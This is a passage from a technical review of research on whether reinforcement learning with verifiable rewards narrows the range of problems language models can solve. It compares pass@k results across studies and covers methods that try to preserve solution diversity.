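Wu and colleagues tested whether the objective causes the losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in two ways and drew 256 samples on each of six mathematics benchmarks. Across the six, supervised fine-tuning gained 101 problems and lost 50, while RLVR with the DAPO algorithm gained 48 and lost 112.

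They conclude that the loss comes from the RLVR objective itself. But the two methods used different information, which was also a weakness of Yue and colleagues' comparison of RLVR with distillation.

The amount of training also matters. In another DAPO run, which started from a distilled 1.5B model, the tuned model had gained 16 OlympiadBench problems and lost 24 after 60 steps. After 300 steps, it had gained only 5 and lost 61, so some of the early gains had disappeared.

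### Where new solutions come from

Wu and colleagues found clear gains in a few Reasoning Gym tasks, such as a harder version of graph coloring. They offer two explanations. In some tasks, the starting model could often get the separate steps right but rarely all of them in one answer. In others, it had part of the skill but did not follow the required answer format.

A calculation shows how much the first of these can matter. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and a model has an independent 0.5 probability of getting each one right. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the probability per step to 0.99, the model will succeed 82% of the time. Each correct step was already common before training, but even 10,000 samples from the starting model would have only about a 1% chance of containing a complete solution.

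RLVR may have difficulty learning a long task if it trains on the whole task from the start, because almost no rollout earns a reward. But it can learn the steps on shorter tasks and then combine them. This could make the long task solvable in practice without teaching any step that the base model could not do. Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the gains never come from solutions entirely absent from the base model's distribution, but no finite number of samples can establish this.

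### More varied words, fewer answers

Wu and colleagues also measured two kinds of entropy in 32 samples per problem. *Token-level entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, averaged over all positions in its answers. *Answer-level entropy* measures how evenly the samples are spread over different final answers. If half of the samples give 12, a quarter give 9 and a quarter give 15, the answer-level entropy is 1.04 (with natural logarithms). If all of them give 12, the entropy is zero, even if their wording differs.

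The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, before and after RLVR.

| Tuned model | Token-level entropy | Answer-level entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 69.2% → 75.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 69.2% → 74.7% |

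Answer-level entropy fell in all four models, but token-level entropy rose in two of them. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning creates more points at which the text can branch. This may explain the rise in the DAPO model, whose responses became much longer, but ProRL's responses became shorter on average. Token-level entropy is therefore a poor guide to how much a retry can help.

Answer-level entropy also falls when a model simply becomes more accurate, so the counts of problems lost are better evidence of harm.

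### How lost variety can hide a gained skill

Pass@k depends on which methods a model tries and how well it carries them out. Training can make a model better at carrying out methods while narrowing the range it tries, and at large k, pass@k may reflect only the narrowing.

Suppose each problem can be solved by only one of four methods. The base model picks a method at random and, when it picks the right one, carries it out correctly 4% of the time, so θ is 0.01 on every problem. The tuned model always uses the same method on a given problem. It uses the right method on 60% of the problems, and on those it carries the method out correctly 80% of the time.

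| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Success when using the right method | 4% | 80% |
| Pass@1 | 1% | 48% |
| Pass@256 | 92% | 60% |

The tuned model succeeds with the right method twenty times as often as the base model, but its coverage is 32 points lower. If someone told both models which method to use, and both could follow the instruction, the tuned model would succeed on 80% of attempts at each problem and the base model on 4%. A lower pass@256 therefore does not prove that the tuned model has learned nothing, or even that it has forgotten the methods it no longer uses.

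The example shows only that this is possible. The temperature test by Yue and colleagues doesn't establish whether it happens in practice, because a higher temperature may not make a model switch methods. A more direct test would be to name a method in the prompt and compare the two models again. The hidden skill doesn't help someone who only resamples the same prompt, since the tuned model keeps choosing the wrong method on the remaining 40% of problems.

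### Longer and broader training

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is a training recipe that NVIDIA published in 2025. Its developers argued that earlier experiments had covered too few domains and stopped too soon for real exploration. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's solutions. To keep its samples varied during long training, they used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model so that the penalty did not hold the model close to its original starting point.

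*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second version was trained for 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and Reasoning Gym, with 16 rollouts per prompt. Mathematics performance had plateaued by step 3,000 and declined with further training.

The counts above by Wu and colleagues test the ProRL models hard, using far larger sampling budgets than most studies. In Reasoning Gym, they concentrated on tasks that ProRL's developers had singled out as difficult for the starting model. The tuned model gained solutions on some of these tasks and lost them on others, such as puzzles about family relationships. Overall, the second version gained 12 more problems than the first and also lost 12 more. Four of ProRL's developers co-wrote the study, so it is hard to dismiss as hostile criticism.

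Liu and colleagues then continued training from the second version with 512 rollouts per prompt instead of 16, and mathematics performance began improving again. Their explanation is that an update can lower the probability of correct tokens that appear in none of the rollouts, and using more rollouts leaves out fewer of these tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 is missing from all 16 rollouts 85% of the time, but from all 512 only 0.6% of the time. In their simulation with a very large number of rollouts, no correct token lost probability.

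The simulation covers a single choice among tokens that are each either right or wrong. The argument that pass@k must rise also assumes that the probability of a correct answer does not fall on any problem. Because the model uses the same weights for all problems, more rollouts on the training problems do not guarantee that this probability won't fall on new ones.

### Adding a teacher

If every rollout on a problem fails, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from that problem, however many rollouts there are. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to get around this. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per training problem to find the problems at the edge of what the model could solve, fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran ordinary GRPO.

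The experiments used five starting models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely between models. It raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B by 14 points and lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 15.

Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge mathematics, got none of the AIME 2024 problems right on the first attempt and only 15.2% of MATH500. This suggests many of its answers were badly formatted or cut off, in which case part of the improvement may come from fixing that. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The benchmark scores imply that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 53 problems unsolved before training, but a separate count gives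 86.

The result still suggests that a small number of outside solutions can help a model solve more problems within 256 samples, but it does not show that reinforcement learning alone can do this.

### The limits of small k

Some reports of a lasting lead come from tests that provide little evidence about large k. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on questions about gene editing. The tuned 7B model stayed ahead of its starting model as k increased, while the pass@k curves of the 1.5B models crossed. They suggest that larger models may be better at gaining accuracy without losing variety. But each question has five answer options, so blind guessing would find the right one within 16 attempts 97% of the time.

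Even without multiple choice, a study that stops at k = 16 cannot test the claim about hundreds of attempts. A model solves a problem with θ = 0.005 only 8% of the time within 16 samples, but 99% of the time within 1,024. Any advantage the base model has comes mostly from such problems.

### OpenAI's programming results

OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 did better with 50 submissions than o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further reinforcement learning on programming, did with 10,000. This result is commonly given as a counterexample to narrowing, but with o1 named instead of o1-ioi.

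OpenAI tested o1-ioi and o3 on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the maximum score is 600 and a gold medal took about 360 points. With 50 submissions per problem, which OpenAI picked from 10,000 candidates by an elaborate procedure, o1-ioi scored 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362.14. A checkpoint of o3 later scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI chose the 50 samples on which o3 had used the most computation out of 1,024, so o3 also made far more than 50 attempts per problem.

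o3 was much stronger than o1-ioi in this comparison, but both had gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Testing whether that training narrowed o3 would require giving its starting model the same number of attempts, and the paper has no such results for either system's starting model. The two may also have had different starting models, and o3 had more recent training data. If o3's starting model could score 450 points with 10,000 submissions, for example, o3 would have lost coverage at that budget and still have beaten o1-ioi.

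The paper offers some evidence that a heavily tuned model can benefit from many attempts. Fifty random submissions per problem from o1-ioi would have scored 156 points on average, less than half the score from 10,000 submissions. Its samples were therefore varied enough to keep adding points well beyond the first 50.

### Results by model and sampling budget

| Study | Starting and tuned models | Largest k | Result |
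|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mostly Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B, with several RLVR versions | 128 to 1,024 | Starting model ahead at large k in most comparisons |
| Wen and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 1,024 on AIME | Base model catches up by final answers; tuned model stays ahead when the judge checks the reasoning |
| Wen and colleagues, code | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B | 1,024 | Tuned models ahead on most versions of LiveCodeBench |
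| Wu and colleagues | Eight pairs, 1B to 14B, including ProRL | 8,192 in mathematics; 16,384 in puzzles | More problems lost than gained in every pair, though some differences could be chance |
| *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after reinforcement learning | 64 | Base model solves all 29 problems that training had fixed |
| Cai and colleagues | Five models of 7B to 8B, with RLVR and a teacher | 256 | Average coverage rises by 9.8 points with the teacher and falls by 0.5 without |
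| *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* | o1-ioi and o3, without their starting models | 10,000 submissions for o1-ioi; 50 from 1,024 samples for o3 | o3 scores higher; no test of narrowing |

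## Why reinforcement learning removes alternative solutions, and training that keeps them

Wu and colleagues found that RLVR usually removes more problems from the set a model can solve than it adds, even though the reward favors only correct answers. Researchers have proposed several reasons: training may spend most of its updates on problems the model already solves, the reward is the same for every correct solution, and habits learned on one problem may carry over to others. These explanations are compatible, but the first two can lower coverage only in combination with the last.

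### Updates on problems the model already solves

On a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − θ)^k. Its derivative with respect to θ, which measures how much a small improvement in θ is worth, is

k(1 − θ)^(k − 1)

The derivative of pass@256 with respect to θ is 256 at θ = 0, and raising θ from 0 to 0.001 increases pass@256 by 0.23. At θ = 1/8, the derivative is about 4 × 10^−13, so raising θ further adds practically nothing to pass@256.

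In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) base their explanation on this difference. With eight rollouts per problem, the lowest nonzero success rate that can be observed in training is 1/8. If θ is 1/8, the chance that 256 samples all fail is (7/8)^256, or 1.4 × 10^−15. Pass@256 on this problem is already almost 1, so more training can't noticeably improve it, but RLVR keeps training on the problem. Chen and colleagues call these updates *overtraining*.

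A problem can produce one success in eight rollouts even if its θ is far below 1/8. With θ = 0.005, at least one of eight rollouts is correct about 4% of the time, and pass@256 is only 0.72. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculate the expected derivative under a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ as equally likely before any rollouts. The expected derivative is 0.27 after one success, compared with 8.73 after none. A hard training set contains more problems with a very small θ than this prior assumes, so a single success there leaves more room for improvement.

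The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, on about 7,500 problems from the MATH training set for 20 epochs without a KL penalty. During the run, the share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After epoch 5, success on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, but accuracy on MATH-500 stayed around 72%. Averaged over two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, pass@1 went from 37.3% at epoch 5 to 37.7% at epoch 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

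The last 15 epochs reduced coverage and barely improved accuracy, but they account for only about half of the total loss in coverage. The base model's average pass@256 on the two benchmarks was 79.7%, so the other half of the loss happened in the first five epochs, when pass@1 rose by more than ten points.

Chen and colleagues also tracked 976 held-out problems individually, with 256 samples per problem at each checkpoint. By epoch 20, the model had gained 38 problems and lost 152. Some of these changes are noise, but those with at least five correct samples are less likely to be. If θ has not changed and the tests before and after training yield five correct samples in total, all five fall in the later test only about 3% of the time. Of the lost problems, 32 had at least five correct samples before training, while only three of the gained problems had that many after it.

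The paper argues that RLVR nevertheless makes some unsolved problems solvable, citing 134 of the 265 problems the base model had missed that were solved at one or more of six checkpoints. This is weak evidence, because six more rounds of sampling would produce many successes without any training. A problem whose success probability θ stays at 0.001 has a 78% chance of being solved at least once in the 1,536 samples from six rounds.

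To test this explanation, the researchers trained separate models, each only on problems with zero, one, four or eight correct rollouts out of eight. Training on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct rollouts tended to lower it, and the declines grew with the number correct. The paper shows these results only in a plot.

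The number of successes also determines the direction of the updates, which makes the result hard to interpret. Training can only make the sampled answers less likely when all eight rollouts are wrong, and more likely when all eight are right. The model that kept its coverage was therefore never rewarded for a correct answer. Lowering the probability of a common wrong answer makes other answers more likely, which could preserve variety even on problems the model often solves. A cleaner test would add a model trained only on the wrong rollouts from problems it usually gets right.

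Ordinary GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of eight correct rollouts. In the same study, it still lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 53.3% to 46.7% on AIME 2025, though the AIME difference is only two problems. Training on groups with both right and wrong answers can therefore reduce coverage too, even without updates on completely solved groups.

### Equal rewards for every correct answer

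Lochab and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, any policy that puts all its probability on correct outputs maximizes the RLVR objective. The expected reward on a problem is the total probability of its correct outputs, which cannot exceed 1, and every such policy reaches 1. A model that always gives the same correct proof therefore earns the same expected reward as one that alternates among five correct proofs.

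The objective neither rewards nor penalizes keeping alternative solutions, but sampling noise can still cause the model to lose them. Suppose a group of rollouts contains eight correct answers and a few wrong ones, and the correct answers come from two equally likely methods. The methods split four to four only 27% of the time. Otherwise, one method appears more often, and GRPO reinforces it more because each correct rollout has the same weight. This early difference then tends to grow, as in the bandit that Dang and colleagues analyzed.

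In the simulation by Lochab and colleagues, when three correct outputs started with equal probability, one won three of five runs and the other two won one each. When the starting probabilities were in the ratio 4:2:1, the most probable output won all five runs, and it did so even at 1.5:1.2:1. Noise therefore determines the winner only if the starting probabilities are nearly equal. On most problems, a pretrained model probably uses one method more often than the others, in which case training will usually make that method even more common.

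d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, looked for the same concentration in real language models. They built tasks with several valid solutions, such as coloring a graph or planning under constraints, and wrote programs that identify which solution an answer uses. Their measure of variety is

1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. It equals the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers use different solutions. If 90% of correct answers use one solution and 10% another, it is 0.18.

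RLVR made Qwen2.5-3B's solutions less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three RLVR objectives and five kinds of task. On the Python tasks, the number of held-out problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

Concentration of this kind need not reduce coverage. On harder graph-coloring problems, all 1,024 answers that d'Aliberti and colleagues drew from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, although 95.1% of pairs of correct answers to the same problem were the same coloring. Someone who wants a choice of colorings would be poorly served, but someone who needs one valid coloring would already have it on the first attempt. (There was no earlier version of the model to compare, so this does not show which training step caused the repetition.)

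### Spillover to other problems

As with the bandit, under either mechanism a model with separate weights for each problem would usually keep solving the problems it already solved, and GRPO would leave unsolved ones unchanged. The 152 problems lost in the study by Chen and colleagues were also test problems, which the model never trained on. Training on some problems must therefore change how the model answers others.

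In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) measured this spillover on the training problems. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned one. They counted every answer the model had produced since training began, not just those from the final checkpoint. With 16 rollouts per problem in each epoch, ten epochs give 160 answers per problem, which they compared with 160 from the unchanged starting model.

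At first, the model in training solved new problems faster than the starting model. Later it slowed down, and eventually the starting model had solved more problems with the same number of samples. Without spillover, this should happen only by chance, because the samples for an unsolved problem would in effect still come from the starting model.

Song and colleagues also found that, on problems that were still unsolved, the model in training had produced fewer different final answers than the starting model. A KL penalty cannot explain the difference, since it pulls the model toward its starting distribution. Song and colleagues conclude that concentrating on answers to solved problems also reduces variety on unsolved ones.

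This count has two weaknesses. The unsolved problems differ between the two cases, which could explain some of the gap. Training may also remove malformed or nonsensical answers, which would lower the count without doing any harm. The fall in the number of problems solved is stronger evidence of a harmful spillover, because neither weakness affects it.

An invented example shows how the mechanisms can combine. Methods A and B both work on many training problems, so they earn equal rewards there, and training gradually settles on A. One test problem, however, can be solved only with B. The starting model tries B on 20% of its attempts at this problem, and 5% of those succeed, so θ is 0.01 and pass@256 is 0.92. If training lowers B's share to 1% on this problem too, θ falls to 0.0005 and pass@256 to 0.12. Further updates on the solved training problems would keep strengthening the preference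 for A even after this no longer improved coverage on those problems.

### Training less on solved problems

If these updates cause much of the loss, leaving them out should prevent it. Chen and colleagues turned their expected derivative into a training weight and called the method Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). It builds on weighted REINFORCE, which gives correct rollouts less weight than wrong ones. With k set to 16, problems with zero, one, two and three correct rollouts out of eight get weights of 6.00, 2.09, 0.66 and 0.19. BBG skips problems with four or more.

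The table gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent. All models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Weighted REINFORCE, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| The same, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
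| The same, skipping problems with 6 or more correct rollouts | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the gain in pass@1 and matched the base model's coverage without clearly exceeding it. It solved two more problems than the base model on MATH-500, the same number on OlympiadBench, and three more on AIME 2025 (19 instead of 16). The score of 81.1% on MinervaMath cannot be exact, because with 256 samples on each of 272 problems, solving 220 gives 80.9% and solving 221 gives 81.25%.

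Stopping early or skipping problems with at least six correct rollouts recovered most of the lost coverage on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath. These results are better evidence for the overtraining explanation than the run on unsolved problems, because these models still learned from correct answers. But skipping problems with many correct rollouts removes more positive than negative feedback, so this test doesn't fully separate the two effects either.

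Each row comes from a single training run. BBG used 512 problems per training step instead of the usual 1,024, so it may have trained less. The researchers counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was right, so a response with several different boxed answers gets several guesses. This could favor one model over another.

### Weighting rare correct answers and hard problems

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method that Lochab and colleagues propose, addresses the indifference directly. Let Z be the total probability of correct outputs, q the model's distribution among them and u the uniform distribution over them. UCPO maximizes

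log Z − τ · KL(u ‖ q)

The only optimum puts all probability on correct outputs and spreads it equally among them. In training, UCPO keeps the total reinforcement for the correct rollouts the same but gives a larger share to the less probable ones. If two correct rollouts have probabilities in the ratio 3:1 and τ is 0.2, the value used in the experiments, the more probable rollout gets 45% of the weight and the other gets 55%.

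The theory treats each output as a distinct solution strategy, but the weights depend on the probability of the individual text. A solution with unusual wording can therefore get extra weight even when its method is common.

Pass@k objectives change the weight of whole problems instead. By the chain rule, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of θ multiplied by k(1 − θ)^(k − 1). With k = 8, the multiplier for a problem with θ = 0.05 is about 89 times that for one with θ = 0.5. BBG builds in the same preference for hard problems. Focal scaling, another method in the comparison, also reduces the weight of problems that the model solves often.

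Lochab and colleagues trained three starting models on 10,000 competition-style problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives average pass@1, then average pass@64, in percent.

| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 |
| Focal scaling | 39.1 / 77.4 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 31.8 / 71.6 |
| Pass@k objective | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 |
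| Entropy bonus in the advantage | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO had the highest average pass@64 for all three models, and only the 1.5B model lost a noticeable amount of pass@1. The pass@k objective raised pass@64 but lowered pass@1 by about five to seven points, and on the 7B distilled model the gain in pass@64 was very small. Other implementations might balance the two metrics better.

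The averages overstate UCPO's advantage because a 30-problem AIME test counts as much as OlympiadBench, which has 675 problems. On OlympiadBench alone, UCPO raised pass@64 over GRPO by 1.6, 0.3 and 2.5 points. The 3,072-token limit for the distilled models probably cut off many of their longer solutions. The table compares the methods with GRPO but omits scores for the starting models, so it doesn't show whether any method preserved the coverage that the models had before training.

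If indifference were the main cause of lost coverage, methods that raise pass@64 should also increase variety among correct solutions. Lochab and colleagues measured this variety as the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that do not appear in the others. UCPO raised the average from 0.182 under GRPO to 0.215. The entropy bonus came close to UCPO's pass@64 on both 7B models but left average variety at 0.181. Much of the gain in coverage may therefore come from something other than a better balance among correct solutions.

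### Rewarding different answers

Song and colleagues counteract spillover with bonuses for trying different final answers. One bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to the same problem since training began. This bonus alone increased the number of training problems solved but did not consistently improve test results. They suspect that repeatedly returning to wrong answers hurts performance on new problems. A better version subtracts a constant. If the constant is 0.5, the bonus is positive when N is below four and negative when N is above four.

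Their other method uses only the current group of rollouts and penalizes an answer more the more often it appears there. In groups of eight, this raised the average number of different answers per unsolved problem from 4.81 under GRPO to 5.39. On solved problems, the average stayed at 2.28.

Both the corrected history bonus and the penalty for copies beat GRPO at nearly all tested values of k. Late in training, the penalty for copies did better at larger k. But the tests stop at k = 32, so they provide little evidence about rare solutions that take hundreds of attempts to find.

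Different correct solutions to a mathematics problem have the same final answer, so these bonuses cannot favor a second correct method over the first. They can make a model try other answers to problems it keeps getting wrong. The success of the bonuses therefore fits the spillover explanation better than the idea that coverage falls only because one correct method displaces the others.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers for differing in meaning as well as for quality. They trained a classifier to recognize answers with essentially the same meaning, then multiplied each answer's quality score by the share of other answers in its group that differ from it. Because the two are multiplied, a useless answer earns little reward however unusual it is.

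Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general chat prompts with GRPO and a reward for quality alone reduced the number of distinct answers it gave on a novelty benchmark from 5.28 to 2.08. With the combined reward, the number was 5.49, and the model also won more quality comparisons than the one trained for quality alone. The experiment shows that changing the reward can prevent a loss of variety, but it doesn't show that this preserves the ability to solve problems, because the prompts had no checkable answers. For competition mathematics, Li and colleagues report that the combined reward improved both pass@1 and pass@k over training for quality alone.

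### Penalties for forgetting the starting model's solutions

A KL penalty can also preserve alternative solutions, but its effect depends on the order of the two distributions in the divergence. Suppose the starting model uses method A 90% of the time and method B 10%.

| Share of B after training | KL(tuned ‖ starting) | KL(starting ‖ tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 0.105 | 1.06 |

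The usual penalty, in the middle column, hardly rises as B disappears because it averages over the tuned model's outputs, which almost never use B. The version in the last column averages over the starting model's outputs, so it keeps growing. UCPO uses a similar order, with the uniform distribution first, so the penalty is large when the model gives any correct output very little probability.

A paper's formula does not always show which version of the KL penalty was used in training. Song and colleagues point out that the KL estimate commonly used with GRPO has a biased gradient, so training with it in effect minimizes the second version even when the paper's formula is the first. Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty lowered pass@128, but this result is therefore not necessarily evidence about the usual penalty alone.

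d'Aliberti and colleagues varied the strength of a KL penalty while training Qwen2.5-0.5B. Stronger penalties preserved more variety among correct solutions but lowered pass@8. The penalty worked well on the Python and planning tasks, where the starting model already used many different solutions.

### Practicing solutions after they become rare

Most of these methods can reinforce a correct solution only when it appears among the current rollouts. d'Aliberti and colleagues remove this limitation by storing the first correct example of each solution the model finds. They periodically train the model on all stored examples with equal weight, so a solution found once gets as much of this training as one found a thousand times. They call the method Re:Max when they add it to MaxRL, a training objective that combines pass@k for different values of k.

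With Qwen2.5-0.5B, Re:Max's average pass@8 was 90% higher than that of Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. Re:Max also produced 1.9 times as many effective solutions, a count that gives little weight to rarely used ones. Its averages on both measures were also higher than UCPO's.

To test whether equal weighting mattered, the researchers also replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them. On graph coloring, equal weighting recovered about 0.6 more solutions per problem than proportional replay and raised pass@8 by 6.6 percentage points. Averaged over all five kinds of task, the two versions were about equally accurate. Most of the accuracy gain therefore seems to come from replaying stored successes at all, while equal weighting mainly increases variety. Replay needs no extra rollouts, but it adds training updates that the other methods do not get.

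The stored alternatives were useful when the task changed. The researchers took eight answers from each model and then removed an option from the problem, such as a color or an ingredient. After training with replay, the eight answers were more likely to include one that was still valid. For retries on an unchanged problem, the evidence only goes up to pass@8. Eight attempts are too few to show whether replay also preserves solutions that the starting model finds once in several hundred attempts.

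## How correlated retries from a tuned model are

Fresh samples on one problem are independent, whether the model is tuned or base. But the user doesn't know θ, the chance that a sample solves the problem, and each failure makes a low θ more likely. How much a failure lowers the expected chance that a retry succeeds depends on how widely θ varies between problems.

In the invented example with the crossing curves, the tuned model has θ = 0.9 on 60 problems and θ = 0 on the other 40. If it attempts each problem once, it fails on all 40 that it cannot solve and on about 6 of the others. After a failure, there is therefore an 87% chance (40 out of 46) that the problem is one it cannot solve, and a retry succeeds only 11.7% of the time. The base model fails on 82 problems, of which it cannot solve only 10, so its retry succeeds 17.6% of the time, almost as often as its first attempt (18%). The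 tuned model's retry is less likely to succeed than the base model's, even though its first attempt is three times as likely to succeed.

### Measuring the correlation

Suppose a model makes two attempts at a randomly drawn problem, and each attempt counts as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each is correct with probability s, the average of θ, which is pass@1. The variance of each count is therefore s(1 − s). On a particular problem, both attempts are correct with probability θ², so over all problems the probability is E[θ²]. The covariance of the two counts is E[θ²] − s², which is the variance of θ. Dividing by s(1 − s) gives the intraclass correlation:

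ρ = Var(θ) / (s(1 − s))

ρ is 0 if every problem has the same θ, and 1 if the model always succeeds on some problems and always fails on the rest.

Nobody needs to know θ for each problem to calculate ρ. The gain from a second attempt, pass@2 − pass@1, equals s(1 − s) − Var(θ), so

ρ = 1 − (pass@2 − pass@1) / (s(1 − s))

In the invented example, this gives 0.02 for the base model and 0.78 for the tuned one.

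The probability that a retry succeeds after one failure is the gain from the second attempt divided by the probability of failing the first:

(pass@2 − pass@1) / (1 − s) = (1 − ρ) · s

The chance that a retry succeeds is therefore the first attempt's chance multiplied by 1 − ρ. For the tuned model, this is 0.22 × 0.54, or about 0.12.

After k failures, the probability that the next attempt also fails is

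(1 − pass@(k+1)) / (1 − pass@k)

because the numerator is the chance that k + 1 attempts all fail and the denominator is the chance that the first k do. The example's success rates after different numbers of failures are:

| Failures so far | Next attempt succeeds, base model | Next attempt succeeds, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | 54.0% |
| 1 | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 0.13% |

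Treating the tuned model's attempts as independent underestimates the risk of repeated failure. At an accuracy of 0.54, three independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.46³, or about 0.10. The actual probability is 0.40, nearly all of it from the 40 problems the model cannot solve.

### One model before and after reinforcement learning

Published pass@k tables allow the same calculation for real models. In their study of overtraining, Chen and colleagues drew 256 samples per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from several versions of it trained with RLVR. The last three columns below are calculated from their reported scores.

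| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | ρ | Retry succeeds after one failure | Next 255 attempts all fail after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH-500** | | | | | |
| Base model | 64.5 | 76.2 | 0.49 | 33% | 11% |
| REINFORCE | 75.5 | 79.7 | 0.77 | 17% | 33% |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 81.7 | 0.76 | 19% | 31% |
| BBG | 75.6 | 81.6 | 0.67 | 25% | 14% |
| **AIME 2025** | | | | | |
| Base model | 7.4 | 11.4 | 0.42 | 4.3% | 50% |
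| REINFORCE | 10.4 | 13.2 | 0.70 | 3.1% | 56% |
| GRPO | 10.8 | 15.1 | 0.55 | 4.8% | 60% |
| BBG | 9.9 | 15.1 | 0.42 | 5.8% | 41% |

On MATH-500, ordinary RLVR raised ρ, the correlation between attempts at the same problem, from about 0.5 to over 0.75. After a failure, a retry from the GRPO model succeeds 19% of the time, compared with 33% for the base model. If GRPO had raised accuracy to 77.5% without changing ρ, the retry would have succeeded 40% of the time.

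On AIME, ρ also rose, but a retry from the GRPO model succeeded slightly more often than one from the base model, because the GRPO model's higher accuracy outweighed the stronger correlation. None of the AIME differences is reliable, since the test has only 30 problems.

Training also makes it more likely that a long series of retries will all fail. In the standard run on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, pass@256 fell after epoch 5 while pass@1 barely changed. After a first failure, the next 255 attempts all fail in 28% of cases for the base model, compared with about 40% at epoch 5 and 47% at epoch 20. On the test problems in Yue and colleagues' Omni-MATH run, the figure rises from 34% for the base model to 42% after 150 training steps and 50% after 450.

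Engineers who study human error in nuclear power plants use a formula of the same form. THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Swain and Guttmann set out in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), adjusts an operator's chance of failing a task when the previous task has failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five of its dependence levels fit one equation. The adjusted failure rate is a + (1 − a) × the ordinary failure rate, where a is 0 for zero dependence, 5% for low, 14.3% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. For a retry after one failure, ρ takes the place of a. The invented base model's conditional failure rate of 82.4% then falls between zero and low dependence, and the tuned model's 88.3% between high and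 complete. On MATH-500, the real base model is close to high dependence, and the GRPO model is about halfway between high and complete. These familiar labels are not an independent check, since Yang and Park point out that the handbook's values have no documented technical basis. In THERP, an earlier error can also cause a later one, whereas a failed sample doesn't affect the next one.

### What sampling logs show

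In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated ρ from Brown and colleagues' released logs, which have 10,000 samples per problem. The retry column is again (1 − ρ)s.

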